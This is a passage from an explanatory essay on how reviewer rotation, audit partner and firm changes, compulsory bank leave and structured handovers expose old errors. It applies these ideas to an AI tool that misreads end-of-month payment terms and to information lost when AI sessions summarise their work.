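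| Entries compared each month | Recognises every error (*d* = 1) | Misses 30% (*d* = 0.7) | Doesn't know the rule (*d* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 9% | 18% | 100% |
| 40 | 1% | 3% | 100% |

If nobody is checking the work, checking even a modest sample makes a large difference. The company has to set aside time for these checks, because people become more complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. Telling a clerk to be more careful is unlikely to achieve much if the clerk still has a pile of disputed invoices to deal with.

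A clerk who checks entries but misses some errors needs different help. The company could show the relevant contract sentence beside the tool's entry, or mix practice cases with feedback into the clerk's work. Checking more entries also helps. If 20 of 1,000 entries were wrong each month, a clerk who compared them all would almost certainly catch at least one, even with a 30% chance of missing each one. Rarity alone therefore poorly explains why an error would last six months when every entry is checked.

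The formula assumes that each miss is independent of the others, which makes the middle column too optimistic. A clerk who skims past the words "end of month" in one contract will probably skim past them in the next, and a second clerk with the same habits may too.

In the last column, the clerk considers the contract's wording and the tool's entry the same, so a slower reading will produce the same verdict, perhaps with more confidence. The physicians who accepted a wrong answer because a citation seemed to support it were in much the same position, as were NASA's reviewers when the project teams told them that the erosion was safe.

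The clerk has nothing that contradicts the entry, such as a written rule for calculating each kind of payment term, or an invoice on which the supplier has printed a later due date than the one in the accounts system. Once the clerk has both dates, noticing the difference takes very little skill, but somebody still has to treat it as an error rather than another quirk of the system.

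## How rotating people brings old errors to light

When a clerk doesn't know the rule for end-of-month terms, the company can give the checking to someone else. The next clerk may know the rule and spot the error in the first contract. If the next clerk doesn't know it either, the error remains.

### The chance that somebody recognises it

Let *b* be the share of possible reviewers who cannot recognise a particular error, however long they look at it. If the company picks one reviewer at random and keeps that person, the error stays undetected for good with probability *b*. If it draws *k* reviewers one after another, each independently of the others, the error survives only when none of them can recognise it. The probability of that is

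*b*^*k*

With *b* = 0.5 and four reviewers, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%.

| Share who cannot recognise the error | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Four reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*k* is the number of different people, not the number of changes. Two clerks who swap desks every month for ten years are still two reviewers, and in the 50% row there is a one in four chance that both miss the error.

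The same model gives a rough estimate of how long detection takes. Suppose each reviewer stays for *r* months and anyone able to recognise the error does so at once. On average, *b*/(1 − *b*) reviewers serve before one who can recognise the error arrives, so it lasts another *r* × *b*/(1 − *b*) months. If reviewers change every six months, the error lasts another six months when half of them can't recognise it, and another two years when 80% can't.

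A new reviewer is, on average, no better than the old one and just as likely to miss a new error. Rotation should therefore bring out more old errors without making new ones rarer, and researchers can look for this pattern in auditing.

Four clerks who learned the job from the same manual are not four independent draws. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the company's training leaves out end-of-month terms altogether, in which case nobody it trained can recognise the error. Otherwise each clerk misses the rule with probability 2/7. One clerk still fails half the time, because 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5. But four clerks now fail with probability

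0.3 + 0.7 × (2/7)^4 ≈ 0.30

instead of 0.06, and hiring a hundred more would not bring it below 0.3. If the training decides everything, so that either all the clerks know the rule or none does, the probability stays at 0.5 and rotation achieves nothing.

Trusting the same tool has a similar effect. A new clerk who is unsure what a clause means may ask the AI tool, which will repeat the misreading that caused the error. The clerk and the tool then have a *shared blind spot*, a kind of error that producer and reviewer both miss for the same reason.

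The formula also assumes that whoever recognises the error gets it corrected. New employees are often in a weak position to insist that everyone before them was wrong. If only half of those who recognise the error can get it corrected, each reviewer has a one in four chance of removing it, and the chance that it survives four reviewers rises from 6% to 32%.

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (James March, 1991) simulated an organisation whose members learned its shared beliefs while it learned from those members whose beliefs were more accurate than its own. When members picked up the shared beliefs quickly, they soon agreed on everything, including the mistakes, and the organisation had nobody left to learn from. Moderate turnover then improved its knowledge in the long run because the newcomers, though they knew less on average than the people they replaced, knew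 different things. The simulated organisation could always tell which members were better informed, but a real manager often can't.

### Changing the audit partner

Auditors check the same company's accounts every year, and in many countries the law requires them to rotate on a schedule. When a company finds an error in its published accounts, it may have to issue a *restatement*, a corrected version that shows which years were wrong. Researchers can therefore compare when an error began and ended with who was auditing the accounts during that time.

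Under US rules that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, two senior people must leave an audit client after five years and stay away for another five. They are the lead partner, who runs the audit, and the review partner, who checks the lead partner's work. The audit firm, most of its staff and its files on the client can stay the same. Regulators hope that the new partner, who didn't approve the earlier procedures, will take a "fresh look" at them.

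US companies did not have to disclose their audit partner's name until 2017. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) therefore identified partners from letters between companies and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, which sometimes copied in the partner by name. After a change of partner, companies discovered and announced restatements more often than companies that had kept theirs, but the frequency of misstatements did not change. This is what we would expect if rotation exposes old errors but does not prevent new ones. Companies with new partners also made larger allowances for tax benefits they might never be able to use, so the new partners may have been less willing to accept optimistic estimates.

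Lennox, Wu and Zhang's *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014) uses Chinese data on *audit adjustments*, the corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. Adjustments were more frequent in a new partner's first year after a compulsory rotation, as expected from a fresh look, but also in the departing partner's last year. Perhaps partners deal with doubtful items when they know that a colleague will soon read their files. If so, part of the benefit comes from announcing a rotation, before the new partner arrives.

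A much larger study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), found however that, on average, audit quality neither fell during a partner's five years nor improved after a change of partner. It used confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of US listed companies. The data covered more than 3,300 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014, with 3,852 changes of lead partner, 62% of them compulsory. The sample was large enough to detect quite small effects, such as a yearly change of 0.07% of total assets in *accruals*, the part of a company's profit that has not yet passed through its bank account.

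The one exception was that companies announced restatements more often in the first two years after a change of partner, as Laurion and colleagues had also found. This measure is the most relevant to old errors, because an announcement makes a past error public, whereas accruals are only a rough sign of whether this year's accounts look unusual. One of several measures may stand out by chance. That is less likely when a second study finds the same result, although both studies covered US listed companies and may have counted some of the same restatements.

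Gipper and colleagues offer two reasons why the average effect is so small. Five years may be too short for an audit to deteriorate much, at least in a country where auditors face inspections and lawsuits. Audit firms also work hard to make the change go smoothly. At large, complex clients, they appear to choose the next partner well in advance and have them "shadow" the outgoing one. The evidence comes from time sheets for these clients, where the outgoing partner's hours fall in their last year while the total for all partners is relatively high. The new lead partner's first year also does not bring the jump in hours seen at smaller clients.

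Shadowing makes sense for avoiding disruption, but it may weaken the fresh look. Someone who spends a year beside the outgoing partner learns the client's business, but also why the predecessor accepted each odd item, so in the model's terms the new reviewer is no longer an independent draw. The study did not test this directly, but its results for bigger changes are consistent with it. When a new lead partner arrived together with a new review partner or senior manager, the client was more likely to restate its accounts, and the auditor was more likely to criticise its internal controls. However, audit firms don't reshuffle whole teams at random, and some of those clients may already have been in trouble.

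New reviewers can also make things worse. *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, which identified rotations from companies' SEC filings, found no material improvement after a compulsory change of partner. Its only statistically significant result, based on somewhat limited evidence, was that accounts audited after a change may be more likely to contain a misstatement, particularly when the audit firm was also fairly new to the client and so neither the partner nor the firm knew the business well.

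### Changing the whole audit firm

When a company changes its audit firm, it also replaces the team and habits that would remain if only the partner changed. A European Union regulation that took effect in 2016 requires listed companies and other public-interest entities to change firms, normally after ten years. The PCAOB wanted a similar rule for the United States but met opposition in Congress in 2013.

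Comparing companies that changed auditors with companies that did not can mislead, because badly run companies fall out with their auditors more often. A short relationship may therefore be a consequence of bad accounts. Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, reduced this problem by counting the auditor's years with the client only up to the start of a misstatement, so a long misstatement could not increase the tenure figure. They measured how long the misstatement lasted by counting the consecutive annual reports that were wrong.

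Singer and Zhang examined 3,465 misstatements that began between 2000 and 2013. If the auditor had served the company for three years or less when the misstatement began, it affected an average of 0.92 annual reports. If the auditor had served for eleven years or more, the average was 1.49. An error that the company corrected before its annual report counted as zero. Much of the gap disappeared after they allowed for differences between the companies, since long-serving auditors tend to have larger clients, whose misstatements last longer. After that adjustment, misstatements were 9.4% shorter under the newer auditors, and 6.4% longer under the long-serving ones, than under auditors who had served for four to ten years.

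Nearly all of the decline came in an auditor's first ten years, when each extra year was associated with misstatements lasting about 2% longer. After ten years there was no significant further change. If that is right, the European limit comes too late to prevent most of the harm. Singer and Zhang argue that any American limit should be shorter.

This comparison leaves out every case in which the auditor changed while the accounts were wrong, so it shows what happens as auditors settle in, not when a new one arrives. To answer the second question, Singer and Zhang used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms, which forced its clients to find a new auditor whether their accounts were good or bad. They found 87 former clients with misstatements that had begun in 2000 or 2001 and were still running when the clients changed auditors. They matched these with 868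 misstatements that had begun in the same quarter at companies of similar size. Those companies were clients of other large firms and had the same auditor throughout the misstatement.

The misstatements lasted 2.98 years on average at the former Andersen clients and 3.43 years at the others, a difference of about five and a half months. Some of Andersen's clients had followed their old audit team to its new employer, so they changed firms but kept their team. Singer and Zhang could not see directly which clients had done this, so they scored each one on five signs that made it likely, such as Andersen having dominated the client's industry in its state. Each additional sign cut the estimated benefit by about a quarter of its full size. If the new firm's name or reputation had caused the benefit, keeping the old team should not have reduced it.

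The new auditors might also have looked harder because Andersen's work was under suspicion after the Enron scandal. If so, the effect should have been larger at clients of the Andersen offices involved in the best-known scandals. It was not significantly larger. But those offices had handled only about 16% of the 87 clients, or roughly 14 companies, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

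The errors were slow to emerge even with a new auditor. The typical misstatement at a former Andersen client covered three annual reports and had started in 2000 or 2001, so the new auditor had probably approved at least one wrong report too. The data don't show whether the auditor, the company or a regulator found the error. Singer and Zhang excluded purely clerical errors, but their sample still includes deliberate misreporting as well as honest misjudgements.

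More recent figures look dramatic at first. According to the PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025), 29% of the companies that announced a major restatement between 2005 and 2024 had changed auditors in the year before. In the broader population, which also includes the companies that restated, an average of 11% changed auditors each year. Roughly 3% of companies made a major restatement in a given year. Combining these averages gives an approximate chance of a major restatement for a company that has recently changed auditors:

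0.03 × 0.29 / 0.11 ≈ 8%

and for a company that has not:

0.03 × 0.71 / 0.89 ≈ 2%

New auditors who find old errors would produce such a gap. So would companies that quarrel with their auditor over doubtful accounts, or auditors who resign because they no longer trust a client, but in these cases the trouble came before the change of auditor.

Problems with an audit can come before a change of partner. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*, examined 3,973 partner changes and found that partners who left before their five years were up had more often been involved in restatements or had work that PCAOB inspectors criticised. They found no such link when partners left for ordinary reasons such as retirement. A manager who compares teams with high and low turnover could wrongly credit turnover with exposing errors, because people also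 leave teams whose work is already going wrong.

The Andersen comparison is stronger evidence than the PCAOB's percentages, although it rests on 87 companies and the percentages cover twenty years, because Andersen's clients did not choose when to change auditors. Together with the two findings on restatements after a change of partner, it is fair evidence that new people bring old errors to light. The evidence also suggests that errors that last for years are found only months sooner, and perhaps little sooner when the newcomer inherits the old team.

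### Compulsory leave in banks

Banks use a much shorter kind of rotation. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) tells American banks to keep employees in sensitive posts, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance after illegal trading had caused large losses at banks. It remains in force and was last revised in October 2025. According to BankersOnline's *What Is Required for Vacations by the FDIC?*, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has a similar policy for all bank officers and employees.

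The absence must be long enough for all pending transactions to clear. The bank must cut off the employee's remote access to its systems, and colleagues may not carry out instructions the employee sends in. Above all, somebody else must process the employee's daily work, because this reveals unusual activity. A small bank can continuously rotate assignments instead of sending people on leave. Managers who grant an exception must document it and inform the internal auditors.

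The Federal Reserve gives fraud as the reason for this leave, since most embezzlers have to be present all the time to hide their schemes. An honest error persists without anyone hiding it, and the contract tool will misread the clause whether or not the clerk is there. The error can come to light only if a substitute does the clerk's work, so leave during which the work piles up would do nothing about honest errors.

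Evidence on how well compulsory leave works also comes from fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000, and a typical fraud ran for 12 months before detection. In organisations with job rotation or compulsory leave, the median loss was 49% lower, according to *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary by the accounting firm Porte Brown.

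ACFE says only that such controls are "associated with" lower losses, which does not establish that compulsory leave halves the loss. Other controls on Porte Brown's list were associated with similar reductions: 55% for management review, 53% for data monitoring, and 50% each for surprise audits and a formal code of conduct. A code of conduct has the same figure as surprise audits even though it cannot catch a thief directly, so part of the figure probably reflects the kind of organisation that has codes, audits and leave policies all at once.

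Organisations with fewer than 100 employees may also have nobody to cover for an absent bookkeeper, and they differ from large firms in many other ways. The sample contains only discovered frauds that an examiner investigated, so it can't show how many frauds compulsory leave prevented or how many went unnoticed despite it.

The figures also measure fraud rather than errors, since ACFE counts a case only if someone deliberately misused an employer's resources for personal gain. A misread clause might be easier to find than fraud, because fraudsters choose what to hide and can adapt to a leave policy, for instance by stopping for two weeks. But a fraudster's behaviour can also make colleagues suspicious, and a misread clause produces no such warning signs. The 49% therefore can't be used to estimate what rotation would do for the contract company.

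### What rotation costs

Newcomers need time to learn. Gipper and colleagues found that in the first year after a change of partner, audits took significantly more hours while the client paid lower fees. The fees rose again over the following years, so the audit firms eventually recovered most of the cost. The extra hours were much greater when the audit firm itself was new. The US General Accounting Office, cited by Singer and Zhang, estimated the additional cost of a first-year audit at up to 20% of the total.

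Extra hours don't always make up for a lack of experience. After a company changed audit firms, PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find fault with the audit, although the new auditor was also more likely to report weaknesses in the company's controls. A newcomer may notice errors the predecessor missed, but may also miss some that the predecessor would have caught.

In the accounts department, the outgoing clerk may know which supplier sends every invoice twice and which of the tool's warnings are harmless. The new clerk will query correct entries, and colleagues will have to answer. If only the outgoing clerk would have recognised the next silent error, moving that person will delay its detection.

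Rotation is easiest to justify where the harm from an undetected error keeps growing, as it does with the early payments to suppliers. A new clerk slows the work for only a few weeks. For a task whose results nobody uses again, that delay could easily outweigh the benefit of finding old errors.

### Rotation in AI-assisted work

No published study appears to have tested whether changing the people who check an AI tool's output helps find errors sooner. The case for doing so rests on the model and on evidence from audits and banks, where the audit partner or trader who leaves is the person who made the decisions. When the clerk leaves, however, the tool that read the contracts stays and goes on reading them in the same way.

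A company could therefore follow the banks' rule exactly and still find no errors. While the clerk is on leave for two weeks, the tool keeps running with the clerk's settings and instructions, and the substitute only approves a list of finished entries. The effect is much the same as if a bank employee on leave had sent in instructions from home. For the leave to help find errors, the substitute has to do part of the tool's job, for example by working out the payment terms of some contracts before seeing what the tool entered.

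How often the clerk should change depends mostly on how long a newcomer takes to become useful. The model from the previous section, in which the clerk compares a sample of entries with the contracts each month, can be extended to several clerks. Let *p* again be the share of wrong entries and *d* the chance that a clerk who knows the rule recognises one. If *n* is now the number of entries that each clerk compares after learning the job, the chance that the error survives *k* clerks is

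[*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *pd*)^*n*]^*k*

The table shows the result after one year when 2% of entries are wrong and 20 are compared each month. Half of the possible clerks don't know the rule, and the other half miss 30% of the wrong entries they look at. Every clerk starts as a newcomer and finds no errors while learning.

| A new clerk arrives every | No learning time | One month to learn | Two months to learn |
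|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 52% | 52% | 53% |
| 6 months | 35% | 39% | 44% |
| 3 months | 26% | 38% | 59% |
| 1 month | 21% | 100% | 100% |

If new clerks were fully effective from the first day, the company should change clerks as often as possible. If they need a month to learn the job, changing every three months is hardly better than changing every six, and requires twice as many handovers. If they need two months, changing every three months is worse than keeping one clerk for the whole year. These numbers are invented, and a company can substitute its own, but they suggest changing clerks about twice a year for routine work that someone can learn in a few weeks. The five-year rotation of audit partners would be far too slow for a tool that makes 20 wrong entries a month.

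The company needs both more checking and more rotation, because checking gives a clerk more chances to see the error and rotation makes it more likely that one of the clerks will recognise it. If one clerk compared 100 entries a month instead of 20, the error would still have a 50% chance of surviving the year, because half of the possible clerks would not recognise it however many contracts they saw. With four clerks in turn, each taking a month to learn and then comparing 100 entries a month, that chance would fall to about 8%.

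A stint also has to be long enough for the consequences of an entry to appear. A substitute who stays for two weeks in March might enter an invoice that is not due until the end of April, watch the tool set a due date and leave before the payment goes out. Applied here, the Federal Reserve's requirement that pending transactions clear would mean a stay of at least two months, unless the substitute also checks old invoices.

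It makes sense to rotate the person who checks and leave the person who runs the tool in place. The company then keeps someone who knows the suppliers and the tool's harmless quirks and can answer newcomers' questions. Evidence from auditing only slightly supports staggering changes in this way. *The Effects of Staggered and Simultaneous Audit Partner Rotations on Audit Quality* (2025) reports partial support for a positive effect on quality when the two partners who sign an audit change at different times. But Gipper and colleagues found more restatements when several members of a team changed together. A company that suspects its whole team has grown used to an error might therefore accept the extra disruption of changing several people at once.

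The choice of successor matters more than the timing of the change. A clerk who took the same training course and has used the same tool for two years adds little. Someone from purchasing who has negotiated payment terms, or a recruit from a company that kept its accounts by hand, is more likely to know something the present clerk doesn't. Such people will ask more naive questions, which the company should answer from the contract itself rather than from the tool's explanation of it. They should also look at some contracts before anyone tells them how the department usually treats each clause. Otherwise they may adopt their predecessor's assumptions, as an audit partner's successor may when learning only by shadowing.

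Small teams can run out of new people. Once both clerks in a two-person department have checked the terms, swapping them again won't reveal an error that neither can recognise. They could trade a day's checking each month with the sales department, whose staff read payment terms from the seller's side, or ask a former colleague to come in twice a year. Wu could have asked a friend who had never seen the system to do some of the weekly half-hours of reading.

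## What a handover reveals and what it loses

A company that changes its contract clerk twice a year has to explain the job to each newcomer, and the explanation can expose an error. Suppose the outgoing clerk writes, "The tool enters the number of days, and the system counts from the invoice date." The newcomer, who has bought goods on end-of-month terms, asks what happens when a contract counts from some other date. Neither knows, so they open a contract to check.

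The same handover can also help the error persist. Suppose the outgoing clerk looked at a few dozen entries in the spring, saw nothing odd and now writes "payment terms checked". The newcomer takes this to cover all the contracts and spends the time on disputed invoices. The next clerk copies the line into the next set of notes, and by then nobody knows who did the checking or which contracts they looked at. The notes may also leave out the clerk's habit of adding a few per cent to the cash forecast because payments always run ahead of it, which was the last visible sign of the misread clause.

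### When one anaesthetist relieves another

Researchers have looked for both effects in operating theatres, where one anaesthetist often takes over from another during an operation. Cooper and colleagues (1982), in *Critical Incidents Associated with Intraoperative Exchanges of Anesthesia Personnel*, searched a collection of more than 1,000 preventable mistakes and equipment failures for those that involved a handover. The relieving anaesthetist had discovered an existing problem more often than the handover had caused one. To take over, a newcomer has to look at the drugs, the gas supply and the monitors, which the person who set them up may have stopped doing.

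These incidents came from anaesthetists' own accounts, which probably over-represent errors that a handover revealed. A colleague spotting the wrong drug is memorable, but harm from an unmentioned detail may appear hours later, when nobody connects it with the handover. The exchanges also included short breaks, after which the first anaesthetist returned with their knowledge of the patient. Later research, such as the review *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, often counts only permanent handovers.

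Large studies of hospital records made handovers look dangerous. *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care* covered 138,932 adults who had surgery at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. Among patients with no handover, 8.8% died in hospital or had a major complication. The share rose with each additional handover, to 21.2% among those with four or more. After adjustment for differences between the patients and their operations, however, each extra handover went with only 8% higher odds of a bad outcome. Four of them would multiply the odds by

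1.08^4 ≈ 1.36

which takes a risk of 8.8% to about 11.6%. Most of the raw gap therefore came from the kinds of patient and operation that tend to involve many handovers.

*Association Between Handover of Anesthesia Care and Adverse Postoperative Outcomes* (Jones et al., 2018) examined 313,066 major operations in Ontario. In 1.9% of them, the first anaesthetist handed over completely and did not return. Of the patients in these operations, 44% died, went back into hospital or had a major complication within 30 days, compared with 29% of the others. Adjustment reduced the gap from 15 percentage points to 6.8. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, which followed 102,156 heart-surgery patients in the same province, also found more deaths after handovers, at both 30 days and one year.

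Other studies found no association between handovers during surgery and worse outcomes for patients. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* found none in its own data. It also reports that an analysis of more than 140,000 anaesthetics at an American university hospital found none after allowing for the length and difficulty of the operation and the patient's other illnesses.

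Meersch and colleagues (2022) then ran a randomised trial, *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality, Readmission, or Postoperative Complications Among Adults*. They assigned 1,817 seriously ill patients at 12 German hospitals to operations with or without a complete handover. About 30% of the handover group died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication within 30 days, compared with 33% of the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 6.8 percentage points fewer bad outcomes with a handover to 1.9 points more.

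Chance is a poor explanation for the disagreement with Ontario, because an increase of 6.8 points lies well outside that interval. The length of the operation is a better explanation, because an operation that runs into trouble in the afternoon is more likely to still be going when the anaesthetist's shift ends. The trouble then leads to the handover, rather than the other way round. Researchers can adjust for what the hospital recorded, but records seldom capture everything that made an operation go badly. Random assignment avoids this problem because a patient's condition doesn't affect who gets the handover.

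The handovers themselves may also have differed. Complete handovers were rare in Ontario, and some were probably hurried, while the German hospitals planned theirs and the staff knew they were in a trial. Meersch and colleagues therefore give good evidence that a planned handover does not cause harm on the scale of the Ontario figures, but they can't rule out an increase of a percentage point or so, or greater harm from a rushed handover.

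The trial measured patient outcomes, but not how many mistakes the newcomers found or how much information they never received. Equal outcomes could mean that the benefit of finding mistakes and the harm from losing information roughly cancel out, or that both are small. Either would give the accounts department a reason to try to lose less information at handovers while still having someone new look at the work.

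### Giving the handover a structure

I-PASS is a method hospital doctors use to hand over patients at the end of a shift. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action items, situational awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats back the main points. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) describes its introduction, with training and feedback, at nine children's residency programmes in the United States and Canada.

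The study compared 10,740 admissions before and after the change. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from care fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. The study had no concurrent control group, so other improvements in those months could have contributed. But injuries that better care could not have prevented hardly changed, which makes a general decline in illness or reporting a less likely cause.

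Better handovers don't always lead to measurably better results. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) assessed 705 electronic handovers. Eighteen months after the doctors adopted I-PASS, eight of nine handover elements were still better than before, but readmissions had not changed significantly. Keeping people to the format is also difficult, though *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors.

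Even a short checklist helps people pass on and remember information at a handover. PPAHS's *Could Intraoperative Handoff Checklists Prevent Medical Errors?* (2015) describes one that a team led by Aalok Agarwala gave anaesthetists at Massachusetts General Hospital to use when they relieved each other. With the checklist, the anaesthetists passed on more about drugs and fluids, and more of those taking over could recall the patient's details afterwards.

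All of these methods improve the transfer of what the outgoing person knows. If that person believes something false, the newcomer will receive it clearly and repeat it back correctly. A perfect I-PASS handover in the accounts department could include the false sentence "the tool reads payment terms reliably". So the company needs both good notes and a step in which the newcomer looks at the contracts without the notes.

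### What to pass on

For AI-assisted work, the notes have to cover the tool as well as the task.

| What to pass on | In the contract example | Why the newcomer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The exact text the tool receives, with the date of every change | A paraphrase can leave out the line that causes the error |
| Model version | The model, its settings and any updates the supplier has announced | If errors began on the date of an update, the update is the first thing to investigate |
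| Data sources | Where the tool finds the contracts, and whether it also sees later amendments | The tool may read an outdated contract perfectly |
| Manual corrections | Entries the clerk has overwritten, and the few per cent added to the cash forecast | A correction that recurs every month may be covering up an error |
| Known exceptions | The supplier that sends every invoice twice | The newcomer can tell what is odd but harmless |
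| What nobody has checked | Whether the tool handles terms that count from the end of the month | The newcomer knows where to look first |

The last row is the hardest to fill in, because people rarely keep track of what they haven't done. One way is to list every kind of payment clause with the date someone last checked an entry of that kind against the contract. Any clause without a date belongs in the row. The list should be drawn from the contracts rather than memory, because a clerk who has never noticed end-of-month terms will leave them out.

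The notes should also record how the clerk knows each thing. "Compared 40 entries from March with the contracts; all 40 counted from the invoice date" takes a minute longer to write than "payment terms checked", but from it the newcomer can see that the check did not cover end-of-month terms.

### Redoing old cases before reading the notes

The newcomer's first task can be a *handover test*. Before reading the notes or learning how the department treats each clause, the newcomer redoes a few finished cases from the original documents without seeing the first answers, then compares the results with the answers in the system. Auditors call redoing work this way *re-performance*. No study appears to have measured what such a test finds in AI-assisted work, so the case for it rests on the reasoning below.

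In the contract example, the manager picks 20 old contracts, with one invoice for each. The outgoing clerk shouldn't choose them, because someone asked for good examples tends to pick typical ones. The newcomer works out each due date without the AI tool and writes it down with the sentence in the contract that supports it. For an invoice dated 3 March and a clause that allows 30 days from the end of the month, the newcomer writes 30 April, but the accounts system has 2 April.

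How the manager chooses the contracts matters a great deal. Only 2% have the clause, so the chance that a random sample of 20 includes at least one is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

and if only half of all newcomers can read the clause correctly, the test finds the error about 17% of the time. A sample of 50 would contain the clause 64% of the time, at two and a half times the work. Suppose instead that the manager searches the contracts for their payment sentences, sorts these by wording and finds ten versions. Two contracts of each version also make 20, and the sample is now certain to include the clause. The chance of finding the error rises to 50%.

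It may be somewhat higher in practice, because anyone who works out a date has to decide which day to count from, and may stop to ask even without knowing the rule.

A difference shows only that one of the two answers is wrong, and sometimes the newcomer is mistaken. Perhaps the supplier agreed to shorter terms in a letter that isn't in the contract file. At this point the notes become useful, and the outgoing clerk should still be there to explain. If the clerk can point to the letter, the matter is settled, but if the only explanation is that the department has always done it this way, someone should ask purchasing or the supplier.

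Twenty contracts at 15 minutes each take five hours. If the test finds the clause at the end of the sixth month and the company corrects the entries at once, it avoids 1,140 early payments over the next six months. The test also works when the previous clerk has left without warning, because the contracts are still there, but the differences will then take longer to resolve.

### Handovers between AI sessions

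An AI agent may hand over its work many times in a single task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task approaches that limit, many agent programs have the model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary. In systems with several agents, the main agent often gets back a short report from each of the others instead of the full record of what they did.

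Suppose the contract tool works through the month's 1,000 contracts in 20 sessions of 50. In the first session it comes across the end-of-month clause, finds that the accounts system has no field for it, and enters "30 days" with a note asking someone to confirm it. The summary for the next session reads "End-of-month clauses: enter 30 days". Because the summary leaves out the request for confirmation, the stopgap becomes a rule that the tool has no reason to question in the remaining sessions.

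If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping the request for confirmation, the chance that it survives all 19 handovers is

0.95^19 ≈ 38%

This figure is invented, and it assumes each summary keeps or drops a note independently of the others. A note that survives several summaries may be worded in a way that helps it survive the next. But once a summary drops the note, later sessions can't recover it from the summaries alone.

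In DELEGATE-52, the Microsoft test of repeated edits, later sessions could not repair earlier damage because they never saw the original document. The Claude Code bug deleted the model's older reasoning, so the model no longer had the reasons for its earlier choices. But neither case shows how often a summary drops a doubt or turns a guess into a fact, so neither provides a figure to replace the invented 95%.

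Software has one advantage over a departing clerk in that a company can keep the whole record cheaply. The tool can write each open question to a file that later sessions may add to but not rewrite, so a doubt no longer has to be carried through 19 summaries. The tool can also cite the source contract for each rule in a summary, so a new session can open that contract before applying the rule.

A new session can also take the handover test, by reading a few old contracts before it receives the summary. If its entries differ from the earlier ones, a person should look at the contracts. If the entries match, the company has learned less than it would from a human newcomer's matching entries, because the same model may have misread the clause again.

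### Who answers for the error

Someone who finds the misread clause also has to know whom to tell, and many organisations have not decided who that should be. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) presents a survey by the Wharton School's AI research centre and the research firm GBK Collective, led by Jeremy Korst, Stefano Puntoni and Sonny Tambe. The survey covered 1,416 leaders and employees at US companies, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026).

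The researchers asked managers who should answer for a "consequential" error by an AI system. Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that about a quarter named the employee using the system, another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team. Around 10% blamed the supplier, and about as many were unsure. *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, reports that when Korst asked senior leaders the same question, they most often replied that they had never thought about it.

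The survey records opinions about blame, and it doesn't show that errors last longer when people disagree about who is responsible. When an error is obvious, the disagreement may not delay the repair much. Entrepreneur describes an American retailer whose AI tool sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. Thousands of them contacted the company, which had to respond whoever was to blame. Suppliers paid four weeks early put no such pressure on anyone. If the clerk and the risk team each think the other deals with the tool's errors, the early payments can continue even after both have noticed something odd.

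A handover is a convenient time to settle this, because the company is already transferring responsibility for the work. The notes can name one person who owns the payment terms from a given date and must act on any reported error in them. That person needs the power to act. Báo Hà Tĩnh cites advice from Reuters to assign responsibility by authority and actual control, not automatically to whoever used the AI last. A clerk who can't change the tool's instructions or stop it from posting entries is a poor choice of owner, even if that clerk regularly approves its work.

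The new owner also inherits the entries already in the system. It makes sense to make that person responsible for reporting and correcting old errors without blaming them for those errors, since a newcomer who expects blame has a reason not to look. If the clerk leaves before a successor arrives, the manager can own the terms in the meantime and have the tool prepare entries without posting them.

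## Independent review by people

The person who now owns the payment terms could ask a colleague to look over the tool's entries. The colleague's chance of finding the misread clause depends heavily on how independent the check is, and many checks only appear to be independent.

A reviewer is more likely to repeat the original mistake or pass over it if they produced the work, saw the first answer before forming their own, used the same method or source as the original work, or would lose something by finding an error.

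| Reviewer in the contract example | Produced the work? | Saw the first answer? | Same method or source? | Loses by finding an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk who set up the tool scans its entries | Partly | Yes | Yes, the tool's own entries | Yes, if the manager blames the set-up |
| A colleague compares the entries with the contracts | No | Yes | Same contracts, own reading | Perhaps, if it makes work for the team |
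| A colleague has the same AI tool read the contracts again | No | No | Yes, both | No |
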